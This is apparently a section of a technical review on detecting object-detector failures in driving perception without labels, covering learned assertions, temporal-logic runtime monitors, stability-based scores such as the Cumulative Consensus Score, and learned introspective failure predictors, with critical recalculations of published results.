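A developer who writes a rule has to decide what counts as suspicious, such as how fast a car can plausibly move between frames. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a system called Fixy that learns this from existing labels. The user chooses features, such as the volume and speed of a box, and Fixy estimates how common each value is for each class. It then scores a track by its average log-likelihood. For a truck in two frames, with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 for its volumes and 0.21 for its speed, the score is

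$$\frac{\ln 0.37+\ln 0.39+\ln 0.21}{3}=-1.17$$

Fixy looks for objects that human labellers missed by searching for plausible detector tracks that have no human label. It looks for a detector's own errors by replacing each likelihood $p$ with $1-p$, which ranks the least plausible tracks first.

Fixy was mainly a tool for finding missing labels. On the Lyft driving dataset, 69 percent of its top ten suggestions were real objects that the labellers had missed. A hand-written consistency rule reached 32 percent with its flags in random order and 39 percent with the most confident first. The gap was much smaller on the team's internal data, where Fixy reached 76 percent and the confidence-ordered rule 71 percent. In one fully audited 15-second scene, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing tracks. This is one of the few measurements of recall for such rules, but it covers only one scene, and the errors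 were made by human labellers.

Fixy addresses the main weakness of hand-written rules by finding detector errors that they miss. The team removed every error that the flicker, appear or multibox rules had already found, then checked Fixy's top ten suggestions over five Lyft scenes. Of these, 82 percent were real errors, compared with 42 percent for uncertainty sampling. Many came from tracks without gaps, in which the boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed in implausible ways. The detector's confidence in some of the wrong boxes was as high as 95 percent.

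Fixy can still evaluate a track only by the features that someone chose. A hedge that the detector mistakes for a parked car may have an ordinary volume and a speed of zero, so it doesn't look unusual. An exceptionally long truck would also look suspicious even if the detector was right about it.

### Formal languages for boxes over time

Kang and colleagues acknowledged that some rules about time are awkward to write as ordinary code. In 2018, Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formal language for such rules. It can refer to every object in a frame, to each object's class and confidence, and to earlier or later frames.

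Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks rules in an extended version of this language while a detector is running. One of their rules, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$\forall a:\ \bigl(P(a)>0.8\ \wedge\ \text{inside}(a)\bigr)\Rightarrow \text{Prev}\bigl(\exists b:\ b=a\ \wedge\ P(b)>0.7\bigr)$$

In words, if the detector finds an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object is well inside the image, the detector must also have found it in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. $P$ is the confidence and Prev refers to the previous frame. Requiring the object to be well inside the image avoids flagging objects that have just entered the view.

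If a car disappears from the detections for one frame, it violates the formula when it returns. If it never returns, there is no violation, because the formula starts from objects in the current frame. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image also violates the formula, even if the detector works perfectly.

Another *PerceMon* rule is supposed to require that an object's boxes in consecutive frames overlap by at least 30 percent, but the printed formula is weaker. It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it is the same object, the boxes overlap by that much. Any other object satisfies this condition, so a car could jump across the image without violating the rule as long as the previous frame contained a second car. The formula should require that it is the same object and that the boxes overlap.

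Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the tool with the YOLO detector and a tracker in a driving simulator. One scene had a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road, and another had a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into traffic. They measured only the tool's speed and didn't report how many violations were real failures. With ten objects, each check took about half a millisecond, which is fast enough for live video.

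The original language can't describe spatial relations between objects. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds these in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. The logic can express, for example, that objects must not teleport between frames or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. Another rule requires a new object to receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The detector SqueezeDet violated this rule on KITTI video when it changed a cyclist's class to pedestrian. If the rule is too strict, a developer can relax it to require the correct class in only four out of five frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also applied their rules to the human labels in public driving datasets and found inconsistencies.

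All these languages require someone to express a failure in terms of boxes, classes and distances. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor and Kapoor (2026) instead write rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image. A rule can then require a robot's view to become similar to a picture of its goal, without defining that goal in terms of objects. In robot manipulation tests, the results closely matched the true outcomes. Such rules can cover things that are hard to put into words, but they are harder to inspect because a person can't easily tell why two embeddings are close together.

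## Scores that rate a detector by the stability of its boxes

Consistency rules flag particular boxes. A company about to replace its detector, or to send its vehicles to a new city, may first want a single number for how well a detector works on the new footage. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) computes one without labels. It runs the detector on several slightly altered copies of an image and measures how well the boxes overlap from copy to copy, on the assumption that a better detector gives steadier boxes. Hologram also reruns a detector on altered footage, but to find individual weak detections.

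### From altered copies to a score

The calculation for one image has six steps:

1. Make nine altered copies with mild changes to brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness or colour. None of the changes moves or crops the image, so every object stays in the same place.
2. Run the detector on each copy.
3. Take two copies and calculate the overlap of every box in one with every box in the other. Set overlaps of 0.5 or less to zero.
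4. Match the boxes one to one with the Hungarian algorithm.
5. Average the overlaps of the matched boxes. If no boxes match, the two copies score 0.
6. Repeat this for every pair of copies and average the results.

Suppose copies $i$ and $j$ have $n$ pairs of matched boxes, with overlaps $o_1$ to $o_n$ after step 3, and $M$ is the number of copies. The score $s_{ij}$ of the two copies and the Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) of the image are then

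$$s_{ij}=\frac{o_1+o_2+\dots+o_n}{n},\qquad \text{CCS}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

In an example by Manoharan and colleagues, the detector returns two boxes on each of copies 1 and 2 but only one on copy 3. The boxes on copies 1 and 2 overlap by 0.5625 and 0.6, so that pair of copies scores the average, 0.581. The box on copy 3 overlaps one on copy 2 by 0.588, but it overlaps one on copy 1 by only 0.473, so copies 1 and 3 score 0. The image's score is the mean over the three pairs, (0.581 + 0.588 + 0) / 3 = 0.39.

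The average includes only matched boxes, so a vanished box has no effect as long as another box still matches. Copies 2 and 3 therefore score 0.588 even though one of the two boxes has vanished. If a detector finds ten cars on one copy and one of them on the next, with an overlap of 0.95, the two copies score 0.95. The score also ignores classes, so a box that changes from car to truck does not lower it.

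### When steady failure looks like steady success

Manoharan and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why agreement between copies should indicate correctness. The image contains one object. On each copy, the detector has a probability $p$ of returning a perfect box, independently of the other copies, and otherwise returns nothing. Two copies agree if the detector finds the object on both, with probability $p^2$, or misses it on both, with probability $(1-p)^2$. The expected share of agreeing pairs is therefore

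$$E=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This has its minimum at $p=0.5$ and rises on both sides:

| Chance of a correct detection | Expected agreement | With a score of 0 when both copies are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

A detector that misses the object nine times out of ten has the same expected agreement as one that finds it nine times out of ten. If two detectors find the object with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, their expected agreement differs by $2(p_1-p_2)(p_1+p_2-1)$, so the better detector has the higher expected agreement only if $p_1+p_2>1$. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both probabilities are above 0.5.

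The actual score avoids this by giving 0 to two copies when neither has a box. In the simplified case, the score is then $p^2$ (last column), which always rises with $p$.

However, a correctly empty scene also scores 0. A perfect detector on an empty road therefore gets the same score as one that misses a pedestrian on all nine copies. A detector that mistakes a shadow for a car on every copy may score close to 1 and rank above both. Empty frames also lower the average over a recording, so a quiet road at night can score lower than a busy street even if the detector works equally well on both.

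An empty output is more informative when an image is known to contain an object. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) ran a small YOLO model on each medical image and eight altered versions of it. Of the signals it derived from the nine outputs, the number of empty outputs was the best indicator of failure. Images in polyp datasets usually contain a polyp, but many frames of road video contain no pedestrian.

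The rule for empty copies also applies only when the detector finds nothing. If it finds five cars on every copy but always misses the pedestrian beside them, the score is as high as if the pedestrian were not there.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all nine copies show the same scene with mild changes. A detector might find half of all cars in all nine copies and the other half in none. Its chance of a correct detection is then 0.5. The formula predicts an agreement of 0.5 for this detector, but every pair of copies agrees.

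### What "over 90 percent agreement" covers

Manoharan and colleagues report over 90 percent agreement between their consensus score and three measures that use labels. Their main test compared a Faster R-CNN with a RetinaNet on 1,000 KITTI images. For each image, they checked whether the detector with the higher consensus score also had the higher F1 score.

They excluded images on which the F1 scores differed by 0.018 or less, since neither detector was clearly better there. They also excluded images on which the consensus scores were too close, and tried four thresholds for this:

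| Minimum difference in consensus score | Clear images kept | Agreement with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 67.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.213 | 36.3% | 94.7% |
| 0.665 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 0.906 | 11.5% | 100% |

They chose the second threshold. The first keeps another 31 percent of the clear images. Calculated from the table, the agreement on those images is (0.673 × 0.751 − 0.363 × 0.947) / (0.673 − 0.363), or about 52 percent, roughly the same as a coin toss. Large differences in the consensus score are therefore informative, but small ones are nearly worthless.

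At the chosen threshold, the main comparison covered 130 of the 1,000 images, and the two scores agreed on 124 of them. The comparison excluded images on which the detectors had nearly equal F1 scores, which is impossible on unlabelled footage. About 160 of the excluded images, a quarter of them, also pass the threshold. Without the exclusion, the consensus score would therefore pick a winner on roughly 290 images, and on more than half of them the detectors have nearly equal F1 scores. Choosing the threshold also required labelled images, so a user needs some labels to decide how large a difference to trust.

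The other two measures are OC-cost, here the cost of moving the detector's boxes to the true positions, and pPDQ, which also takes class confidence into account. Manoharan and colleagues tested four pairs of detectors:

| Detectors compared | Threshold | Agreement with F1 | With OC-cost | With pPDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet | 0.21 | 95.4% | 88.9% | 76.4% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 0.119 | 91.2% | 89.2% | 81.1% |
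| RetinaNet, shorter and longer training | 0.111 | 89.1% | 91.4% | 71.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, 1 and 50 rounds of training | 0.062 | 73.3% | 76.9% | 62.3% |

Only three of the twelve figures exceed 90 percent. Agreement with F1 falls as the threshold falls, which fits the earlier finding that small differences mean little. In the last row, the score rated the wrong detector higher on 58 of 217 images even though one of the detectors had barely been trained, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to check an update.

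The consensus score beat simpler signals by a wide margin. Overlap between copies without one-to-one matching agreed with F1 on 56 percent of the images kept, mean confidence on 55 percent, and the stability of the number of boxes on 46 percent. The comparison with mean confidence is hard to interpret because its threshold is listed as 1.00, the largest possible difference between two confidence scores. Varying the random settings of the image changes had little effect on the results.

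The nine runs took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, a minute of video at 30 frames per second takes about eight minutes to process, which is acceptable for recordings but too slow for live use.

### Three related scores

Other researchers have measured stability without altering the image. *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies dropout to the network's features. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the duplicate boxes that non-maximum suppression normally deletes. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) compares neighbouring video frames.

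| Score | What it compares | Labels needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box stability score | Boxes with and without random gaps in the network's features | Labelled datasets to fit the estimate, none for the new dataset | Average error of 2.25 points of mAP for vehicles |
| Prediction Consistency and Reliability | Boxes before and after suppression | The same | Average error of 4.61 points for vehicles and 3.57 for pedestrians, in harder tests |
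| Frame-to-frame consistency | Objects found in adjacent frames | True boxes and identities in the video itself | 83.2% to 97.1% consistency |

The first two estimate mAP. Frame-to-frame consistency needs more labels than mAP does, so it can't replace a labelled test set.

### Frame-to-frame consistency and accuracy

For two adjacent frames, Tung and colleagues count the labelled objects that appear in both, then subtract those that the detector found in only one:

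$$C_{i,j}=\frac{|G_i\cap G_j|-|M_{i,j}|-|M_{j,i}|}{|G_i\cap G_j|}$$

$G_i$ and $G_j$ are the sets of labelled objects in the two frames, and $M_{i,j}$ contains those found in frame $i$ but missed in frame $j$. If two people are in both frames and the detector loses one of them, the consistency is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD scored 83.2 to 97.1 percent on pedestrian tracking videos. At 30 frames per second, a score of 97.1 percent means that the average object switches between found and missed almost once a second, and 83.2 percent means about five times a second. Most of the switches probably come from a few borderline objects.

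Tung and colleagues point out that a detector that finds nothing has a consistency of 100 percent, and they recommend reporting consistency alongside accuracy. They also argue that a detector that always misses the same 5 percent of objects is easier to fix than one that misses a different 5 percent each time, but this is true only once someone knows about the misses.

In the experiments, consistency and accuracy usually improved together. Compressing and then sharpening the images raised Faster R-CNN's consistency by 5.1 points and its accuracy by 3.2. However, correcting brightness and contrast made all four detectors slightly more consistent but three of them slightly less accurate.

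A tracker can replace the labelled identities. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* links the detector's own boxes into tracklets and adds up penalties for very short tracklets and for gaps. It also measures the jitter of box positions and sizes from their frequencies over time, which requires no ground-truth boxes.

*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* found only a weak correlation between stability and accuracy in 256 measurements, from two detectors with eight kinds of post-processing on 16 videos. It scores position only by how much the errors vary, so a box that is always too far left by the same proportion counts as perfectly stable. Smoothing boxes with a tracker made them steadier but hardly more accurate. Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing a video system, because smoothing can improve the score without finding more objects.

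### Estimating mAP for a whole dataset

Yang and colleagues run the detector twice on each image, once normally and once with dropout, which sets a random part of its internal features to zero. They match the boxes from the two runs and average their overlap across the dataset to get the box stability score.

To convert the score $S$ into an estimate of mAP, they fit a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{mAP}}=w_0+w_1S$$

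Fitting the line requires labels. Yang and colleagues took ten labelled vehicle datasets and made 50 samples of 250 images from each, altering the images with changes such as rotation or different brightness. They fitted the line on the 450 samples from nine datasets and estimated mAP on the tenth, then repeated this for each dataset. With a RetinaNet, the estimates were off by 2.25 points on average. The error was 0.89 points on Cityscapes, where the true mAP was 40.2, and 4.79 points on the Roboflow dataset, where the true mAP was 32.8.

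If we ignored the images and guessed that each dataset's mAP was the average of the other nine, the published scores imply that we would be off by 5.0 points on average. Box stability cuts that error by more than half. The best confidence-based method that Yang and colleagues tested had an average error of 4.46 points, only slightly better than guessing. Using the average confidence of the boxes gave an average error of 7.60 points, with an error of 31 points on one dataset. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis of average confidence for radar detectors and concludes that it tends to overestimate performance when conditions differ from the training data.

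Box stability was only slightly better on pedestrians, with an error of 3.29 points against 3.42 for a method based on the uncertainty of the class scores. When the RetinaNet used Swin, a newer transformer network, one confidence-based method did better on vehicles, with an error of 3.44 points against 4.69 for box stability. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout may disturb transformers less.

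Prediction Consistency and Reliability needs only one run of the detector, because it compares each final box with the overlapping candidates from before suppression. It has two parts:

- Reliability concerns final boxes with high confidence. If most of the candidates around such a box are confident too, the detector is probably right, so high reliability goes with high mAP.
- Consistency concerns final boxes with low confidence. The method draws one large box around all the candidates and checks how closely it matches the final box. A close match means that the detector keeps returning to the same spot without becoming confident, which suggests that there is no object. High consistency therefore goes with low mAP.

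Yoo and colleagues also fitted their estimates on images altered with noise, blur, fog, snow and similar damage at five strengths, which they considered more realistic than the earlier alterations. Across both kinds of alteration and four detectors, their average error was 4.61 points for vehicles and 3.57 for pedestrians, compared with 6.94 and 6.22 for box stability. The text of their paper instead gives averages of 5.03 and 3.60 for their method. They could not fully reproduce Yang and colleagues' experiments, and got an error of 3.11 where the original reported 2.25.

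Guessing the average of the other datasets is again informative. The last row of this table is calculated from the true vehicle scores that Yoo and colleagues list:

| Average error for vehicles, four detectors | Fitted on the earlier alterations | Fitted on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Box stability score | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Prediction Consistency and Reliability | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Guessing the average of the other nine datasets | 5.2 | 5.2 |

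When fitted on damaged images, neither method beats the guess. One cause is that a single straight line fits poorly, because detectors have an mAP close to zero on many of these images, and the relationship between the scores and mAP changes there. Leaving out samples with an mAP below 5 reduced the errors to 7.9 and 5.2.

The guess has a weakness too, because it never changes. If a dirty lens halves a detector's mAP, a stability score may fall but the guess won't. These tests can't show how well the scores would detect such a drop, because the test datasets were in their original condition.

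With detectors that handle several classes, box stability had an error of 7.96, almost the same as the 7.75 for Prediction Consistency and Reliability. Combining the two methods reduced the vehicle error on damaged images from 5.7 to 5.2, so they seem to measure partly different things.

Choosing between versions of a detector is easier than estimating mAP, because it only requires ranking them. *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) does this for detectors being adapted to a new environment. Its score partly reflects whether small changes to the trained network's weights make little difference. The score correlated well with performance on standard benchmarks and needed no labels from the new environment.

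### Ranking single frames for inspection

To help find failures, a score should rank the frames with the most mistakes first. The evidence for this use is much weaker than for estimating mAP. Yang and colleagues tried to relate box stability to accuracy on single images and found the correlation "a little weak". Their mAP estimates became reasonably good with more than 50 test images, and those of Yoo and colleagues became stable with more than 150. Averaging over many images removes much of the noise in individual scores, but a reviewer looking for bad frames has to rank them by those individual scores.

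Yoo and colleagues also tested their method on the tenth of each dataset's images where the detectors did worst. Its average error rose to 13.1 points, compared with 13.9 for box stability. The true mAP of these images was low, so the estimates were probably far too high. Fitting the line only on samples with an mAP below 5 reduced the errors to 5.6 and 6.7, but a user would have to know already that the detector was failing. According to Yang and colleagues, very low scores are hard to estimate partly because a detector that misses most objects leaves few boxes to compare.

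Manoharan and colleagues suggest using the consensus score, which is calculated for each image, to pinpoint problematic inputs, but their experiments compare two detectors on the same image. A score that does this well can still rank one detector's images badly, because some images have lower scores for harmless reasons. For example, the same shift reduces overlap more for a small box than for a large one, so a frame with only distant cars would rank as more suspicious than one with nearby cars, even if the detector found every car in both. Frames in which the detector correctly found nothing would rank as the most suspicious.

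A reviewer could remove some of these false alarms by comparing only frames with boxes of similar size. To find out whether the resulting ranking is useful, the reviewer would label the lowest-scoring frames and an equal number of random ones, then compare how many mistakes the detector made in each set. Manoharan and colleagues did not report such a test.

Transformer detectors such as DETR, which return hundreds of predictions and need no suppression, offer a more promising signal for single images. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows that training gives one prediction per object a realistic confidence and pushes the confidence of the others close to zero, even when their boxes are accurate. Low confidence in duplicates is therefore normal in these detectors, so Yoo and colleagues' reliability measure would probably need changes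 to work on them.

The contrast shrinks when the network is unsure which prediction should represent the object. If a prediction has a probability $P$ of being the one that training matches to the object, its ideal confidence that an object is present is

$$\frac{P}{P+w(1-P)}$$

where $w$ is the reduced weight that training gives to background, typically 0.1. A network that is certain gives one prediction a confidence of 1 and the rest 0. If the probabilities are 0.9 for one prediction and 0.1 for another, the ideal confidences are 0.99 and 0.53, so the second is no longer close to zero.

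Park and colleagues rate each image by the contrast between the predictions they keep and those they discard. They report that this contrast correlates strongly with the detector's reliability on each image, in tests on COCO and on clear and foggy street scenes. They need labelled images to decide which predictions to keep, but the images they rate need no labels. The score would still miss a pedestrian whom the network confidently treats as background, because all the predictions there would have low confidence, as they do on an empty stretch of road.

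## Models trained to predict when a detector fails

A stability score can't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector confidently misses every time. A second model might, if it has learned from labelled examples which scenes the detector tends to get wrong. Researchers call this introspection, and it usually has four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled images, preferably ones it didn't train on, because it makes fewer mistakes on images it has already seen.
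2. Compare its boxes with the labels and mark each image as a success or a failure.
3. Train a second model, the failure predictor, to reproduce these marks from the image or from the detector's internal features.
4. Run both models on new video and flag the frames with the highest predicted risk.

A failure predictor can run on new video without annotation, but training it requires annotated data, usually thousands of images with hand-drawn boxes. Ramanagopal and colleagues' random forest is trained in much the same way, but it only classifies possible failures that a tracker or second camera has already flagged.

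The idea began outside object detection. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng et al., 2016) predicted when a drone flying through forest would misjudge depth from a single camera. The predictor used the video itself, and a stereo camera supplied the correct depths for training, so nobody had to annotate images by hand. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) used a detector's internal features to find traffic signs it had missed. The same team then predicted detection quality for whole frames in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020) and for ten-frame windows in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020). *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz et al., 2023) reported that processing the features before prediction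 reduced missed errors by 14 percent on BDD100K, a large driving dataset.

### Layer Feature Attention

A detector's backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into features. Predictors such as the one by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, use only its last layer. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use four stages of the backbone, because early layers preserve fine detail while later ones represent objects and scenes. Their method, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), leaves the detector unchanged and works as follows:

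1. Take the feature maps from the four stages, which have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels.
2. Average each channel over the whole image, which leaves one number per channel.
3. Convert the four lists of averages to the same length, and add a fifth list to collect a summary.
4. Pass the five lists through a small transformer block, which mixes information from the four stages into the summary.
5. Predict from the summary whether the frame contains an error.

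The weight of each stage in the summary comes from the standard attention formula

$$\alpha=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $q$ is a vector calculated from the summary, $K$ contains one such vector for each list, and $d_h$ is the length of each vector. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1.

Keser and Knoll tested LFA with Faster R-CNN and DETR. They used 60 percent of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images to train the detector, 20 percent to train the predictor and 20 percent for testing. For BDD100K they used the official split. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random error frame gets a higher risk score than a random error-free frame, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column below is calculated from the published F1 scores and miss rates.

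| Detector and dataset | AUROC, last layer only | AUROC, LFA | Error frames caught, last layer only | Error frames caught, LFA | Precision of LFA's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.891 | 0.912 | 94% | 79% | 98% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.793 | 0.842 | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.774 | 0.805 | 67% | 87% | 89% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.697 | 0.716 | 96% | 97% | 69% |

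LFA had the highest AUROC in all four settings, but on BDD100K a predictor that used only the detector's confidence scores came within 0.7 points of it with DETR and 1.6 with Faster R-CNN. With an AUROC of 0.716, LFA can catch the 97 percent of error frames shown in the last row only if it also flags at least 26 percent of the error-free frames, and probably far more.

With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21 percent of the error frames, while the last-layer predictor missed 6 percent. The decision threshold is a more likely cause than the one Keser and Knoll give, since LFA also raised fewer false alarms. A user could lower the threshold to catch more errors. Keser and Knoll say LFA missed more because DETR's accuracy left few error frames, but the last-layer predictor's F1 score, miss rate and AUROC are compatible only if more than half of the test frames contained an error.

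Much of the improvement comes from using several stages. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, averaging the four stages with equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.820, just over halfway from the last-layer result to LFA's. Learning the weights mattered more at the chosen threshold, where it reduced the share of missed error frames from 28 to 20 percent.

Averaging each channel over the whole image also discards the positions of objects. A pedestrian who covers 1 percent of the image can change these averages only slightly. LFA may therefore be better at recognising difficult scenes than at detecting that a particular person was missed, and its flag doesn't show where in the image the failure is.

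### What counts as a failure

Earlier predictors learned from mAP, which can hide a missed object. Rahman and colleagues' ten-frame predictor treats a window as a failure if its mAP over two classes, vehicles and pedestrians, is below 0.4. Suppose the detector finds every vehicle without any false detections but misses the only pedestrian in all ten frames. Average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0 for pedestrians, so the mAP is 0.5. The window therefore counts as a success, and the predictor would learn to treat that scene as safe.

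Keser and Knoll instead count a frame as an error if any labelled object has no box of the same class with an overlap of at least 0.5. This catches the missed pedestrian, but it gives a missed car that is distant and half-hidden the same weight, and it ignores false detections. Crowded frames are also much more likely to count as errors, because every extra object could be missed. A predictor could therefore do quite well just by estimating how crowded the scene is. Keser and Knoll do not compare LFA with a simple count of the detector's boxes, a comparison that would show how much LFA adds.

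*TRIM* narrows the label to road users within 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to either side. It monitors a lidar detector on nuScenes, using simple statistics of the detector's features over four frames. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. When set to catch half of the error frames, it also flagged 24 percent of the error-free ones. Only 15 percent of the frames contained an error, so about 27 percent of these flags would be correct, less than twice the rate for frames chosen at random. When set to catch 95 percent of the error frames, it flagged 76 percent of the error-free ones. *TRIM* therefore presents its output as a supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

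### Comparing the detector with another network

LFA uses only the detector's own features. If those features hardly respond to a worker in an unfamiliar vest, LFA has little information for predicting a failure. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds features from DINO, a vision foundation model. Such models learn general visual features from very large image collections. DINO draws no boxes here, unlike the models that check detections directly.

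The system, KGFP, combines YOLOv8's features at three scales, mixes in information from DINO and condenses the result to a vector of 64 numbers, $e_d$. Another small network condenses DINO's description of the image to a second vector, $e_w$. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s=\frac{e_d\cdot e_w}{\|e_d\|\,\|e_w\|}$$

Training makes the angle small for images where the detector found every person and large for images where it missed at least one, again at an overlap of 0.5. KGFP accepts an image if the score is above 0.843, meaning the angle is below about 33 degrees. Zimmermann and colleagues chose this threshold so that KGFP would reject 5 percent of the safe images in a validation set.

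KGFP was trained and validated on 64,115 labelled COCO photographs. YOLOv8 had trained on the same photographs, so its failures on them may not be typical of its failures on new images. On 2,693 separate photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of all people, but 84.5 percent of the people in images that KGFP accepted. The second figure is higher because KGFP sets aside images in which YOLOv8 probably missed someone, which are the images a reviewer would want to see.

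Its AUROC was 0.929, which isn't comparable with LFA's because the images and labels differ. A predictor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1 percent on the images it accepted, compared with 84.5 percent for the full method, so combining DINO's features with the detector's matters. The angle matters less, since replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered the result only to 83.7 percent.

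### Failures that never flicker

LFA and KGFP judge each image separately, so they don't need a detection to change between frames. For example, KGFP correctly flags misses in COCO's photographs, which have no neighbouring frames. If a detector misses the same pedestrian in a video for ten seconds, the predictor has the same information in each frame as it would for a brief miss.

This is good evidence that learned predictors can catch some consistent failures. However, none of these studies measured recall separately for objects that a detector misses throughout a video. Such objects could be harder to flag, because the detector may have only weak features for them.

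Rahman and colleagues' traffic sign system looks for regions where the detector's features are strongly active but the detector has returned no box, then uses a classifier to separate missed signs from other active regions. At 80 percent recall on Belgian roads, its precision was 90.0 percent. But this recall counts only missed signs with an active region at the right place, so it excludes signs that produced no activity in the features.

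*TRIM* offers indirect evidence about misses that persist across frames. One version predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as errors in the current frame, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.692 respectively. The paper suggests this could be partly because errors persist from frame to frame. A direct test would use labelled video to find objects that the detector misses in every frame, then compare the predictor's scores for those frames with its scores for similar frames without a miss.

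### Conditions absent from the training data

The main objection is that the predictor may fail under the same unfamiliar conditions as the detector. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that training data cover only a small part of what a system may encounter and tend to underrepresent rare conditions. This applies to a predictor's training data too. If no training image contains a neon vest, the predictor has no example of the detector missing one.

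Neither *TRIM* nor Keser and Knoll tested their predictors on a different dataset. The tests of other predictors gave mixed results:

| Predictor | Measure | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame, trained on KITTI | AUROC | 0.85–0.90 | 0.83–0.86 on BDD100K |
| Per-frame, trained on BDD100K | AUROC | 0.80–0.82 | 0.59–0.70 on KITTI |
| Ten-frame, several combinations | AUROC | not reported | 0.86–0.93 on KITTI, BDD100K or Waymo |
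| Missed signs, trained on Belgian roads | Precision at 80% recall | 90.0% | 90.8% on German roads |
| KGFP, trained on COCO | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.80 on average over six new domains |

The lowest AUROC, 0.59, came from a detector and predictor that were both trained on BDD100K. On KITTI, this predictor warned of 81 percent of the failing frames, compared with 52 percent on BDD100K. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the system becomes more useful in a new environment. But to reach 81 percent with an AUROC of 0.59, it must also have raised false alarms on at least 28 percent of the good frames.

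The ten-frame predictor is the best evidence against the objection. Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset, the predictor on a second and tested both on a third. The predictor therefore learned from footage already unfamiliar to the detector, and probably learned more about how features change on new roads as a result. Training also included artificial rain, fog and snow. A baseline with features like those in Ramanagopal and colleagues' random forest never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

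Some of the published figures for the ten-frame predictor contradict each other. In one setting, it reportedly catches 95.3 percent of failing windows at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but needs a rate of 10.9 percent to catch 95 percent. A low average score over ten frames may also be easier to predict than a single missed object, so the result doesn't show that LFA would transfer equally well.

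With Faster R-CNN, LFA's largest learned weight was on the second stage for KITTI (0.50) and on the third for BDD100K (0.67), so a predictor trained on one dataset may rely on features that are less informative on the other. The best layers also seem to depend on the sensor. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) found that earlier layers improved error detection for lidar detectors.

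Weather affected the traffic sign predictor more than the move to another country did. At 80 percent recall, simulated rain reduced its precision to 89.1 percent on Belgian images and 83.0 percent on German ones, and simulated fog reduced it to 76.5 and 79.3 percent, respectively.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on more extreme changes, using the threshold they had set on ordinary photographs. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found, first in all images and then in those each method accepted.

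| New images | All images | Accepted by KGFP | Accepted by the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

KGFP helped in every domain, but much less than on ordinary photographs, where it raised the share by 20 points. On average, the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in images that KGFP accepted as safe. The paper's conclusion contradicts these figures by claiming 85 percent for both familiar and new domains.

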